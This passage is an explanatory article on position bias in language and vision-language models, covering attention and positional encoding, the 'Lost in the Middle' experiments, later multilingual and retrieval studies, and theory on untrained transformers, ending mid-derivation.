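# Position bias in language and vision-language models: how the place of text in a prompt changes its influence

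## How text in a prompt reaches the model's answer

Position bias is a change in a language model's output caused by where content appears in the prompt rather than what it says. A model may answer a question correctly when the relevant passage opens the prompt but get it wrong when the same passage is in the middle. In a multiple-choice test, it may lean towards option A regardless of what that option says. People use these models to answer questions from retrieved documents, grade other models' work and compare job applicants, and in each case a person or program has to put the material in some order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found a strong bias in several of the small ones and much less in some of the largest.

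### One row of tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Raschka, 2026, *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*). An embedding layer then replaces each ID with a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model works only with vectors from then on. This layer gives every occurrence of "fox" the same vector, wherever it appears in the prompt.

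A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text in a single sequence and answers in text. In the model that the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, a separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide and computes a vector for each. A small network then merges every four neighbouring vectors into one vector of the same length as a text token's. The image vectors take their places in the sequence like those of any other token, according to a summary of the same design in *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

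Qwen2.5-VL divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns every four squares into one token, which gives 1,024 tokens. A ten-word question accompanying the image makes up about one per cent of the input tokens. For the same image, *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens in the later Qwen3-VL, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 256 in Google's Gemma 3.

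### How one token reads another

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that move information between tokens through a calculation called attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a score. In the standard formula, set out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the layer divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting weights add up to one, and the layer uses them to average the values.

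Suppose that in the text "red fox jumps", with each word as one token, the query of "jumps" scores 0 against "red", 2 against "fox" and 1 against itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 (in a real model they are vectors), attention would return the weighted average 0.09 × 10 + 0.67 × 20 + 0.24 × 30, or 21.5. An attention weight is how much a given token's value counts, as a fraction of 1, in the average computed for a token in one layer. A real layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights.

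Most of these models also apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, "jumps" can attend to all three tokens, "fox" to "red" and itself, and "red" only to itself. In an image-first prompt, the question tokens can attend to the image, but the image tokens cannot attend to the question. A question-first prompt reverses this.

After attention, a residual connection adds the layer's result to the vector the token had when it entered the layer. If "jumps" entered as 30, it would leave as 30 + 21.5 = 51.5. Repeated averaging tends to make all the vectors in a row alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains that the residual connection slows this by adding each token's own content back after every round of mixing.

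The model repeats this process in every layer, and Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 72-billion-parameter version. Each layer after the first works on vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens, so an early token affects later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, as Wu and colleagues point out.

The model's output layer uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token. Under the causal mask, only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model then appends the token it has picked, which becomes the new last position, and repeats the process. A passage can affect the answer only through a chain of attention and residual steps that leads to the last position.

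### How the model tracks position

Attention on its own ignores order. With no mask and no signal of position, a transformer would compute the same next word after "The red fox jumps over the gray fox" as after "The gray fox jumps over the red fox", an example from Raschka. The causal mask supplies some order, and *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a model can reconstruct the whole sequence from the mask alone. Nearly all models also add a positional encoding, which tells the model where tokens are. The older GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer. Newer models mostly use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which works inside attention.

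RoPE rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives

score = (R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = q · R((n − m)θ) k

where R stands for a rotation by the angle in brackets and θ is a fixed angle per position. The two separate positions drop out and only the distance between them is left. With θ at 10 degrees, tokens at positions 5 and 8 turn by 50 and 80 degrees, which leaves them 30 degrees apart, and tokens at positions 105 and 108 are 30 degrees apart too. A real model splits every query and key into many pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. Qwen2.5-VL also gives each image token separate position numbers for height and width, so that the encoding reflects the picture's grid even though the tokens stand in a row.

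Moving a passage from the start of a prompt to the end therefore shifts its attention scores, because it is now nearer to the last position. Its tokens can also now attend to all the other passages, whose tokens can no longer attend to it.

### When order should matter

Much of this sensitivity is useful. Shuffling a story's events changes the story, and a correction works only if the model treats it as later than what it corrects. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same fact, such as a meal preference that changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and asked for the current value. The latest update is the right answer, and a model that ignored order could only guess. Strong models still fail at this when the history is complicated. On warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions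 about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) lists patients' changing vital signs and superseded legal clauses as everyday examples of information that gets updated.

Other material, such as answer options, a set of independent documents or a list of job applicants, has no meaningful order unless the prompt gives it one. For example, a model can sensibly favor the top of a list of documents if they are labeled in the prompt as search engine results sorted by relevance. Egressy and Stühmer describe prompts with unordered material as a mixture of text and sets, in which the words inside each option must keep their order but the options can be rearranged.

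For a set of segments, the standard is permutation invariance, meaning that the answer should stay the same when the segments are reordered. Li and colleagues require a model's average accuracy over a collection of questions to stay about the same under any two arrangements of the K segments that accompany each question. Position bias is then a failure to meet this requirement. Egressy and Stühmer are stricter and require identical output for every order of the segments in every prompt.

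The two standards can give very different results. A model might get fifty of a hundred questions right only when the relevant passage comes first, and the other fifty only when it comes last. Its accuracy would be 50 per cent in both arrangements, so the averages would show no bias, even though every answer depended on the order. Egressy and Stühmer detect such cases with a stricter test, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order they try.

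### Reading a curve of accuracies

The usual experiment uses one gold passage, which contains the answer, and several distractors, which do not. The experimenter moves the gold passage to different positions and records the accuracy at each. The invented figures below, in per cent, show the most common patterns.

| Model | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th place | Position gap | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
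| A | 80 | 72 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 20 | Primacy |
| B | 60 | 63 | 66 | 72 | 80 | 20 | Recency |
| C | 80 | 67 | 60 | 66 | 78 | 20 | U-shaped curve |
| D | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 1 | Nearly flat |

Primacy is an advantage for content near the start of the prompt, and recency is an advantage for content near the end. A U-shaped curve has both, with a dip in the middle. The position gap is the difference in percentage points between the best and worst positions. It is the same for models A, B and C, so it can't be used to tell which position is worst.

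The gap has other limits. It can never fall below zero, so chance alone will produce a small one. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, each figure in the row has a standard error of about 2 points. The gap also doesn't reflect the overall level of accuracy. A model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent loses a quarter of its correct answers, while one that falls from 30 to 10 per cent loses two thirds. For this reason *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divides the worst accuracy by the best, so that 1 means no bias. In its tests of models that read images, the LLaVA models scored between 0.33 and 0.67 and always did best when the correct answer came first. The Qwen models scored 0.85 or above.

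The size of the gap also depends on the prompt as well as the model. Li and colleagues ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with the correct option of every question at A, then at B, C and D. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tried, had a gap of 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples and 15.3 points when it included none. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.2 points with the examples and 3.6 without them.

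### Attention, influence and accuracy

Studies of position bias measure three different things: the attention a passage receives, its influence on the output, and the accuracy of that output. A result about one is often repeated as if it were about another.

Attention is the easiest to measure, since the model already computes the weights and a researcher can plot them as a map. The map omits the values that the weights multiply. If "fox" had carried a value of 0 in the example above, two thirds of the attention weight would have added nothing. Heads also differ widely. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked the small model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One head put its weight on the three distances in the report, while two others put theirs on words with no evident relevance to the question.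 Averaging over all heads, a common shortcut, identified the important text well in some models and badly in others.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with the effect of leaving words out and found that the two often disagreed. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned small text classifiers with a single attention step. The debate therefore does not settle whether attention weights reflect importance in transformers with dozens of layers.

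Influence is how much the output changes when an input token is changed or removed. One way to measure it is to blank out the token and run the model again, which takes a separate run for every deletion. The other is to compute a gradient, the rate at which the probability of the predicted word changes when the token's vector changes slightly. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, averaged gradients over 1,000 prompts per model to get a profile of influence by position, and checked it by blanking out tokens. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window along a text so that every word appeared at every position. Scrambling the words hardly changed the profiles of their four models, which is good evidence that the shape of the profiles comes from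 the model and not from the text.

Both methods have limits. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of a deletion. If two passages contain the same fact, blanking out one may not change the output, even though the model used both. Text with a strong influence can also be harmful, as when a distractor leads the model to a wrong answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore leave the link between a U-shaped influence profile and lost accuracy for future work.

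Users notice accuracy, and researchers can test how position affects it by moving the passage that contains the answer, as in the well-known experiment with one answer among twenty documents. This test can miss a bias altogether, because if the questions are easy or the model knows the answers from its training, it will do well wherever the passage is. Accuracy also doesn't show which text a wrong answer came from. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate on a set of changed preferences whether it answered freely or picked from a list, but 82.1 per cent of its errors repeated an outdated preference when it answered freely, against 29.4 per cent when it picked from a list.

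A model can attend to the right part of a prompt and still answer incorrectly. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed 15 models a stream of letters and asked whether each letter matched the one two, three or four places back. When the models missed a match, the attention heads that contributed most to the task attended to the wrong place in only 7 to 16 per cent of cases. Sharpening their attention barely helped, while blurring the identity of the competing letters improved performance in nearly every test. *Mind's Eye* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested models that read images on a set of visual puzzles. The correlation between attention to the correct option and a correct answer was 0.34, and accuracy was only 35.7 per cent even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option.

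Attention still affects the answer. In the update task of Guo and colleagues, the share of attention that Qwen2.5-7B gave to outdated values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it failed than when it succeeded. Redirecting attention to the current value, without retraining, corrected most of these errors in several model families.

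## One answer among twenty documents

By 2023 some language models accepted prompts of 100,000 tokens, while developers had trained many earlier models on 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers knew little about how well the models used such long prompts. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested six models by putting one useful passage at different places in a list of documents. Many later studies copied the test, and the paper's title became the usual name for the dip in the middle of the U-shaped curve.

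### The 2023 experiment

The questions were 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google, such as "who got the first nobel prize in physics". For each query, annotators had marked a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it, and this was the gold passage. The distractors came from a retriever, a program that searches a collection for text relevant to a query. They were the Wikipedia passages it ranked as most relevant to the question among those that didn't contain the answer. One distractor for the Nobel question was about Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won the same prize decades later.

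Liu and colleagues instructed the model to answer using only the search results provided, some of which might be irrelevant. A numbered list of documents followed, and the question came last. The lists had 10, 20 or 30 documents, which came to about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. At each length, they changed only the position of the gold passage. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the answers the annotators had accepted.

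They also asked the questions with the gold passage alone and with no documents at all, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The figures below are percentage accuracies for four of the models with 20 documents.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold passage alone | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 22.0 |
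| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 4.2 |

In the best-known result, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 53.8 per cent of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer was tenth of 20. It scored higher when it was given no documents at all.

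None of the other three models fell below its score without documents, and MPT-30B-Instruct's lowest score was 20 points above its score without them. LongChat-13B had a large gap, but its curve was barely U-shaped. Its accuracy fell steadily until the fifteenth position and recovered by only 2.5 points at the end. The gaps for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct were about 4 points. With 2,655 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so these gaps are probably real, but they are a fifth the size of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

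For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, adding other documents lowered accuracy far more than changing the order did. Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower with the gold passage in the best of the five positions among 20 documents than with the gold passage alone. Moving the passage from the best position to the worst lowered its score by another 4.2 points.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap grew with the number of documents, from 15.6 points with 10 to 22.0 with 20. It was 22.9 with 30, which required the version of the model that accepts 16,000 tokens. On prompts that fit both versions, that one did no better than the ordinary one. The longer-context version of Claude-1.3 also did no better than its ordinary version.

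The researchers tested some simpler explanations for the U-shaped curve. The models might have expected the best search results first, so the researchers shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage was at the very start and rose slightly when it was elsewhere, but the U remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which made the gold passage easier to spot and raised every model's accuracy. GPT-4, which they tested on only 500 questions because of the cost, scored higher than the other models but was still less accurate when the gold passage was in the middle.

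### Looking up a random string

Answering a question about physics prizes takes some understanding of language, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could simply locate something in a long prompt. They gave the models lists of key-value pairs, all random identifiers, and asked for the value that went with a given key. The lists held 75, 140 or 300 pairs, and the longest took up about 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

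Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the target pair was in the middle, and the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell as low as 45.6 per cent with 300 pairs. Some of LongChat-13B's wrong answers had nothing to do with finding the text. When the target pair was near the start of a 140-pair list, the model tended to write code for looking up the key instead of giving the value.

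The researchers then put the requested key before the list as well as after it. Every model became nearly perfect, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got all the 300-pair lists right. The causal mask probably explains the improvement. When the request comes only at the end, the tokens of each pair cannot attend to it, so the model has to find the right pair using vectors computed without any information about the requested key.

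With the 20 documents, repeating the question in the same way raised accuracy only slightly when the gold passage came first and lowered it slightly elsewhere. The difficulty of matching a string therefore doesn't fully explain the dip with real documents.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Those examples commonly put the instruction at the start, so Liu and colleagues suspected that this training might teach models to favor the beginning of a prompt. They compared MPT-30B-Instruct with its base model, MPT-30B. Both had a U-shaped accuracy curve, but tuning weakened the bias, reducing the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to around 4.

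Liu and colleagues found something similar in Meta's Llama 2 models. Tuning, which here included training on human ratings of answers, cut the 13-billion-parameter model's gap from about 20 points to 10 but made little difference to the pattern in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model, tuned or not, mostly showed recency, with little advantage for the start. They suggest that earlier studies had found only recency because their models, with fewer than a billion parameters, were too small to show anything else.

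The comparison shows that instruction tuning is not the only cause of the U, but it can't separate the effect of the network's structure from that of earlier training, because MPT-30B had already been trained on a trillion tokens of text. Tests of two older models whose encoders have no causal mask give a hint about the effect of structure. One of these models, Flan-UL2, had a gap of only 1.9 points on prompts within its training length of 2,048 tokens, but on longer prompts its accuracy also dipped when the answer was in the middle.

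### The same test on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 500 questions in each of four languages, drawn from MLQA, a multilingual collection. They again used 20 documents and put the gold passage in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. The models answered without reasoning first. The table gives the position gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
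|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The average gap falls from 8.0 points in the smallest model to 2.2 in GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, with a few outliers. Most of the improvement, though, comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, despite having 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many. GPT-5.2 has a clearly smaller gap, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

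The gap varies somewhat by language. Averaged over the models, it is 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. In Arabic, larger models no longer have smaller gaps once the smallest model is excluded, and the gap rises from 2.3 points in Qwen3-8B to 5.5 in Qwen3-235B. In English, all the models above 1.7 billion parameters have gaps between 2.1 and 3.5 points. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten answers out of 500, and much of it could be due to chance. Most of the models still did best with the gold passage at either end, so the U-shaped curve has become shallower but has not disappeared.

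Three years of progress may not explain the whole difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap of 22 points and GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 in English, because the tests used different distractors. Liu and colleagues used a retriever to find the most relevant wrong passages, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same collection. Random distractors are easier to dismiss. Small gaps are also not new, since Claude-1.3 had a gap of only 4.2 points in 2023, with the harder distractors.

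### Four answer options

Multiple-choice questions have the same structure on a smaller scale, with one correct option among a few wrong ones. Li and colleagues used all 14,042 MMLU questions in English and 1,425 translated ones in each of four other languages, again moving the correct option through positions A to D. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct option came first, and did not follow the U-shaped pattern.

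They also tested adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which leads a model to write out some reasoning before it picks a letter. The gaps below, in percentage points, are for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step | Japanese, step by step | Spanish, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
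| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

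Model size did not reliably predict the gap when the models answered directly. In English, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points and DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1, both larger than Qwen3-8B's. With step-by-step reasoning, every model's gap in English was about 5 points or less, although DeepSeek-V3.2's had started lower and grew slightly.

A model with little position bias in English can have much more in another language. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English but 20.8 in Chinese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Moving the correct answers in a translated multiple-choice test could therefore change how models rank.

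Worked examples greatly widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap and had a similar effect on some larger models. Five examples, each a question with the correct letter, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap in English from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-30B's from 8.6 to 19.8. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, so a model could pick up a preference from the prompt. When the examples included reasoning, the gap was below 2 points in most of the larger models, but in GPT-5.2 it was 8.1, the highest of that model's four English results.

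### Reasoning before the answer

Some models, often called thinking models, are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning on and off. With 20 documents, both had flatter curves when they reasoned. On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved too. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove and lost some accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to overthinking easy questions.

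To see what thinking changed, researchers examined 65 document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 got right in more positions with thinking than without. In 38 per cent of them, the model without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile contradictory documents. In another 28 per cent, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The researchers found no explanation for the remaining third in the text of the answers.

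Those errors suggest that reasoning helps by making the model go back over the documents and compare them. Reasoning may also help because the model copies out the relevant fact, which puts it close to the last position, wherever it was in the original list. Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, but their evidence comes from two models by one company. The extra tokens make every answer slower and more expensive.

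### Real search results

The prompts in the experiments so far always include exactly one document that contains the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way of building question-answering systems, a retriever searches a collection and puts its top results in the prompt. Several of those results may contain the answer, or none may. Based on their curve, Liu and colleagues suggested that such systems try to move relevant documents towards the start of the prompt, or retrieve fewer documents.

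Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested whether reordering the passages helps. They used three collections of factual questions and four open models: Qwen2.5-7B and three versions of Llama 3 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They first ran a controlled experiment like the one from 2023. Qwen2.5-7B was the most biased of the four models, and its accuracy with five passages varied between 79.0 and 82.7 per cent depending on the position of the passage containing the answer.

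They then measured how misleading each distractor was. Given a question q and a single passage p without the answer, a careful model should decline to respond. They defined the distracting effect as

DE = 1 − P(no response | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model declines. A passage with a DE above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 as a weak distractor. When a prompt held one hard distractor among weak ones and no gold passage, Qwen2.5-7B took the bait 36 to 44 per cent of the time if the hard distractor was near either end, and 28 to 34 per cent if it was in the middle. The places that help a useful passage also help a misleading one.

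One example from Cuconasu and colleagues asks when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The right answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City. The gold passage, which mentions those games, was second in the prompt, and a hard distractor about the Summer Games was fifth. The model answered 1996. When the researchers moved the distractor to third and left the gold passage in place, the model answered 2002.

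Across all questions, adding a single hard distractor in third place lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and adding it in fifth place lowered it by about 7. Both drops are larger than the whole effect of moving the gold passage. Hard distractors are also common in practice. A better retriever finds more of the right passages, but also more that only look right. The top ten results included at least one hard distractor for 65.5 per cent of the questions with the strongest retrieval system, and for 50.5 per cent with a simpler keyword-based one.

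Cuconasu and colleagues used real search results to compare five ways of ordering the top five passages, including the retriever's own ranking, its reverse, a random shuffle, and an order that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model used best. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7 per cent with that last order and 71.0 per cent with the shuffle. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3 and 75.5 per cent across all five. No order differed significantly from the shuffle. With ten passages, they found one exception, a gain of 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B with one of the retrievers, which they consider an isolated case.

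Their explanation is that relevant passages and hard distractors both rank highly, so any rule that moves the top results into good positions moves both. That fits the data, but a simpler explanation may also apply. If several of the retrieved passages contain the answer, one of them will probably be in a good position whatever the order. The models' own knowledge further reduces the effect of position. According to the appendix of Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B could answer 92.2 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA with no documents. The three smaller models were more sensitive to position on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects and where Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 20.4 per cent of the questions unaided.

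The figures do show a slight preference for the end of the prompt. Each of the four models was tested with five and ten passages. Reversing the ranking, which puts the top passage next to the question, beat the original order in seven of these eight comparisons, by up to 2.8 points. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar preference on harder questions that require combining facts from two to four passages. With five passages in the prompt, answers were best when the relevant passages came last and worst when they were in the middle. A system that already ranks its results can put the best one last with no extra effort, and this may help a little.

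Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, offer a reason such studies disagree. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of questions from larger ones and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation. A small set could hide an effect of order or exaggerate it. With only 50 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 7 points, which is large enough to hide a real gap of 4 points or produce a false one.

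Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study of realistic retrieval and traced discrepancies to its narrow range of questions and its use of language models as judges. Cuconasu and colleagues made similar choices, using 500 questions from each collection and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade the answers, though pooling the three collections gave them 1,500 questions per comparison. Gabín and colleagues conclude that the effects of order and prompt length depend strongly on the retriever and the model, and that results from idealized tests do not always carry over to real systems.

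On present evidence, reordering search results is unlikely to raise average accuracy by much. Order can still change individual answers, as in the Olympics question, but these changes can cancel out in an average. A user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers if the documents are in a different order.

### Longer prompts and the newest models

Twenty short passages make a small prompt by current standards, and the U-shaped pattern found in 2023 does not simply carry over to longer ones. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of tests for long prompts, placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama 3, also favored the start, but in long prompts they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

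A Google study, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no dip in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered simple factual questions with high accuracy wherever the relevant document appeared, even when the prompt nearly filled its context window. This is good evidence that developers can remove the effect for plain lookup, but weaker evidence for prompts in which other passages could be mistaken for the right one.

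*VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, compares a model's accuracy when it sees only the pages that contain the evidence with its accuracy when it sees the top three pages from a retriever. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 25.9 points lower with the retrieved pages, even when they included all the necessary ones. In 87 per cent of such errors by the Gemini models, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

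Nobody appears to have published accuracy by position for models released in the second half of 2026. Leaderboards for long prompts usually report one score per task, averaged over whatever positions the evidence occupied, as *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) did for ten earlier models. The closest result for the newest models comes from *VELD-QA*, where GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when the retriever had found every necessary page. That loss includes any average loss from position. The models lost 35 to 39 points when the retriever missed a page.

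## A network before any training

Even the base models tested in 2023 had trained on huge amounts of text. A researcher can isolate the effect of a network's structure by examining one whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing about where useful text tends to appear, so any preference for position must come from its structure. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that an untrained network already has a U-shaped curve, with text at the start and end of the prompt having more influence than text in the middle. The curve measures influence rather than accuracy because an untrained network can't answer questions.

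### More routes from the first token

The idea builds on a theorem by Wu and colleagues about networks that have attention but no residual connections. Under a causal mask, an early token has more routes to the last position than a later one, since more tokens lie in between. With four tokens and two layers, the first token has four routes to the last position, the second has three, the third has two and the fourth has one. With six layers, the counts are 56, 21, 6 and 1.

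Each route carries the product of the attention weights along it, and a token's total influence is the sum over all its routes. Wu and colleagues prove that after t layers the share of any token j after the first is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.01, this limit would fall by 1 per cent per layer for the second token and by 10 per cent per layer for the eleventh. As the number of layers grows, all the influence collapses onto the first token, whatever the text says. The proof depends on the exponentials in the attention formula, which always give every visible token a weight above zero, so no route ever closes completely. Letting each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

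A positional encoding that favors nearby tokens works against the collapse. One such encoding, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for every token of distance. For a token x places before the end, Wu and colleagues find that the influence after t layers is roughly proportional to

(t + x choose x) × e^(−mx)

The first factor reflects the growing number of routes from more distant tokens, and the second is the accumulated penalty. Their product is largest at a distance of t / (e^m − 1). With t = 24 layers and a penalty of m = 0.1, the peak is about 228 tokens before the end. Doubling the number of layers doubles that distance, while raising the penalty to 0.5 with the original 24 layers shortens it to 37 tokens. In a long prompt, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, the reverse of a U. RoPE leads to a similar trade-off, but its bias towards nearby tokens is much weaker.

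An analysis of attention alone therefore predicts either primacy or a hump, but deep pretrained models generally show neither. To test the effect of residual connections, Wu and colleagues trained small networks with and without them. Each network received eight labeled items, followed by a query that matched one of them, and had to output that item's label. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data contained no position bias.

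Without residual connections, deeper networks favored the start more strongly. With them, the effect of depth was irregular. In networks using RoPE, accuracy was 39.4 percentage points higher for the first item than for the last with two layers, 43.6 points higher with six, and only 2.4 points higher with ten. Accuracy in the ten-layer network formed a true U, 17.9 points higher for the first item and 15.3 points higher for the last than for the middle one. This suggests that structure alone can produce a U in a trained network, but the evidence is limited because the U did not reappear when the researchers drew the items from a fixed vocabulary. In their main experiments, the only other U came from training data that favored both ends.

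### Adding the residual connection

Chowdhury's calculation starts with an untrained network, whose queries and keys are random. They match no better for one pair of tokens than for another, so all the attention scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The third token gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three tokens, the fourth gives 1/4 to each of the first four, and so on. Each row of the matrix M holds the weights that one token gives.

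Take four tokens and two layers. After the second layer, the last token's vector is the average of four vectors, each of which is itself an average from the first layer. The first token's share of the result is

1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.521

The last token appears only in the average at its own position, so its share is 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.063. The shares of the four tokens, from first to last, are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. This is a pure primacy effect, since each token has more influence than the one after it.

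Chowdhury writes a layer with a residual connection as

N = (1 − a)I + aM

where I leaves every token as it is and a is the share that comes from attention. A real layer adds the two parts without scaling them down, but this affects every position equally and leaves the shape of the profile the same.

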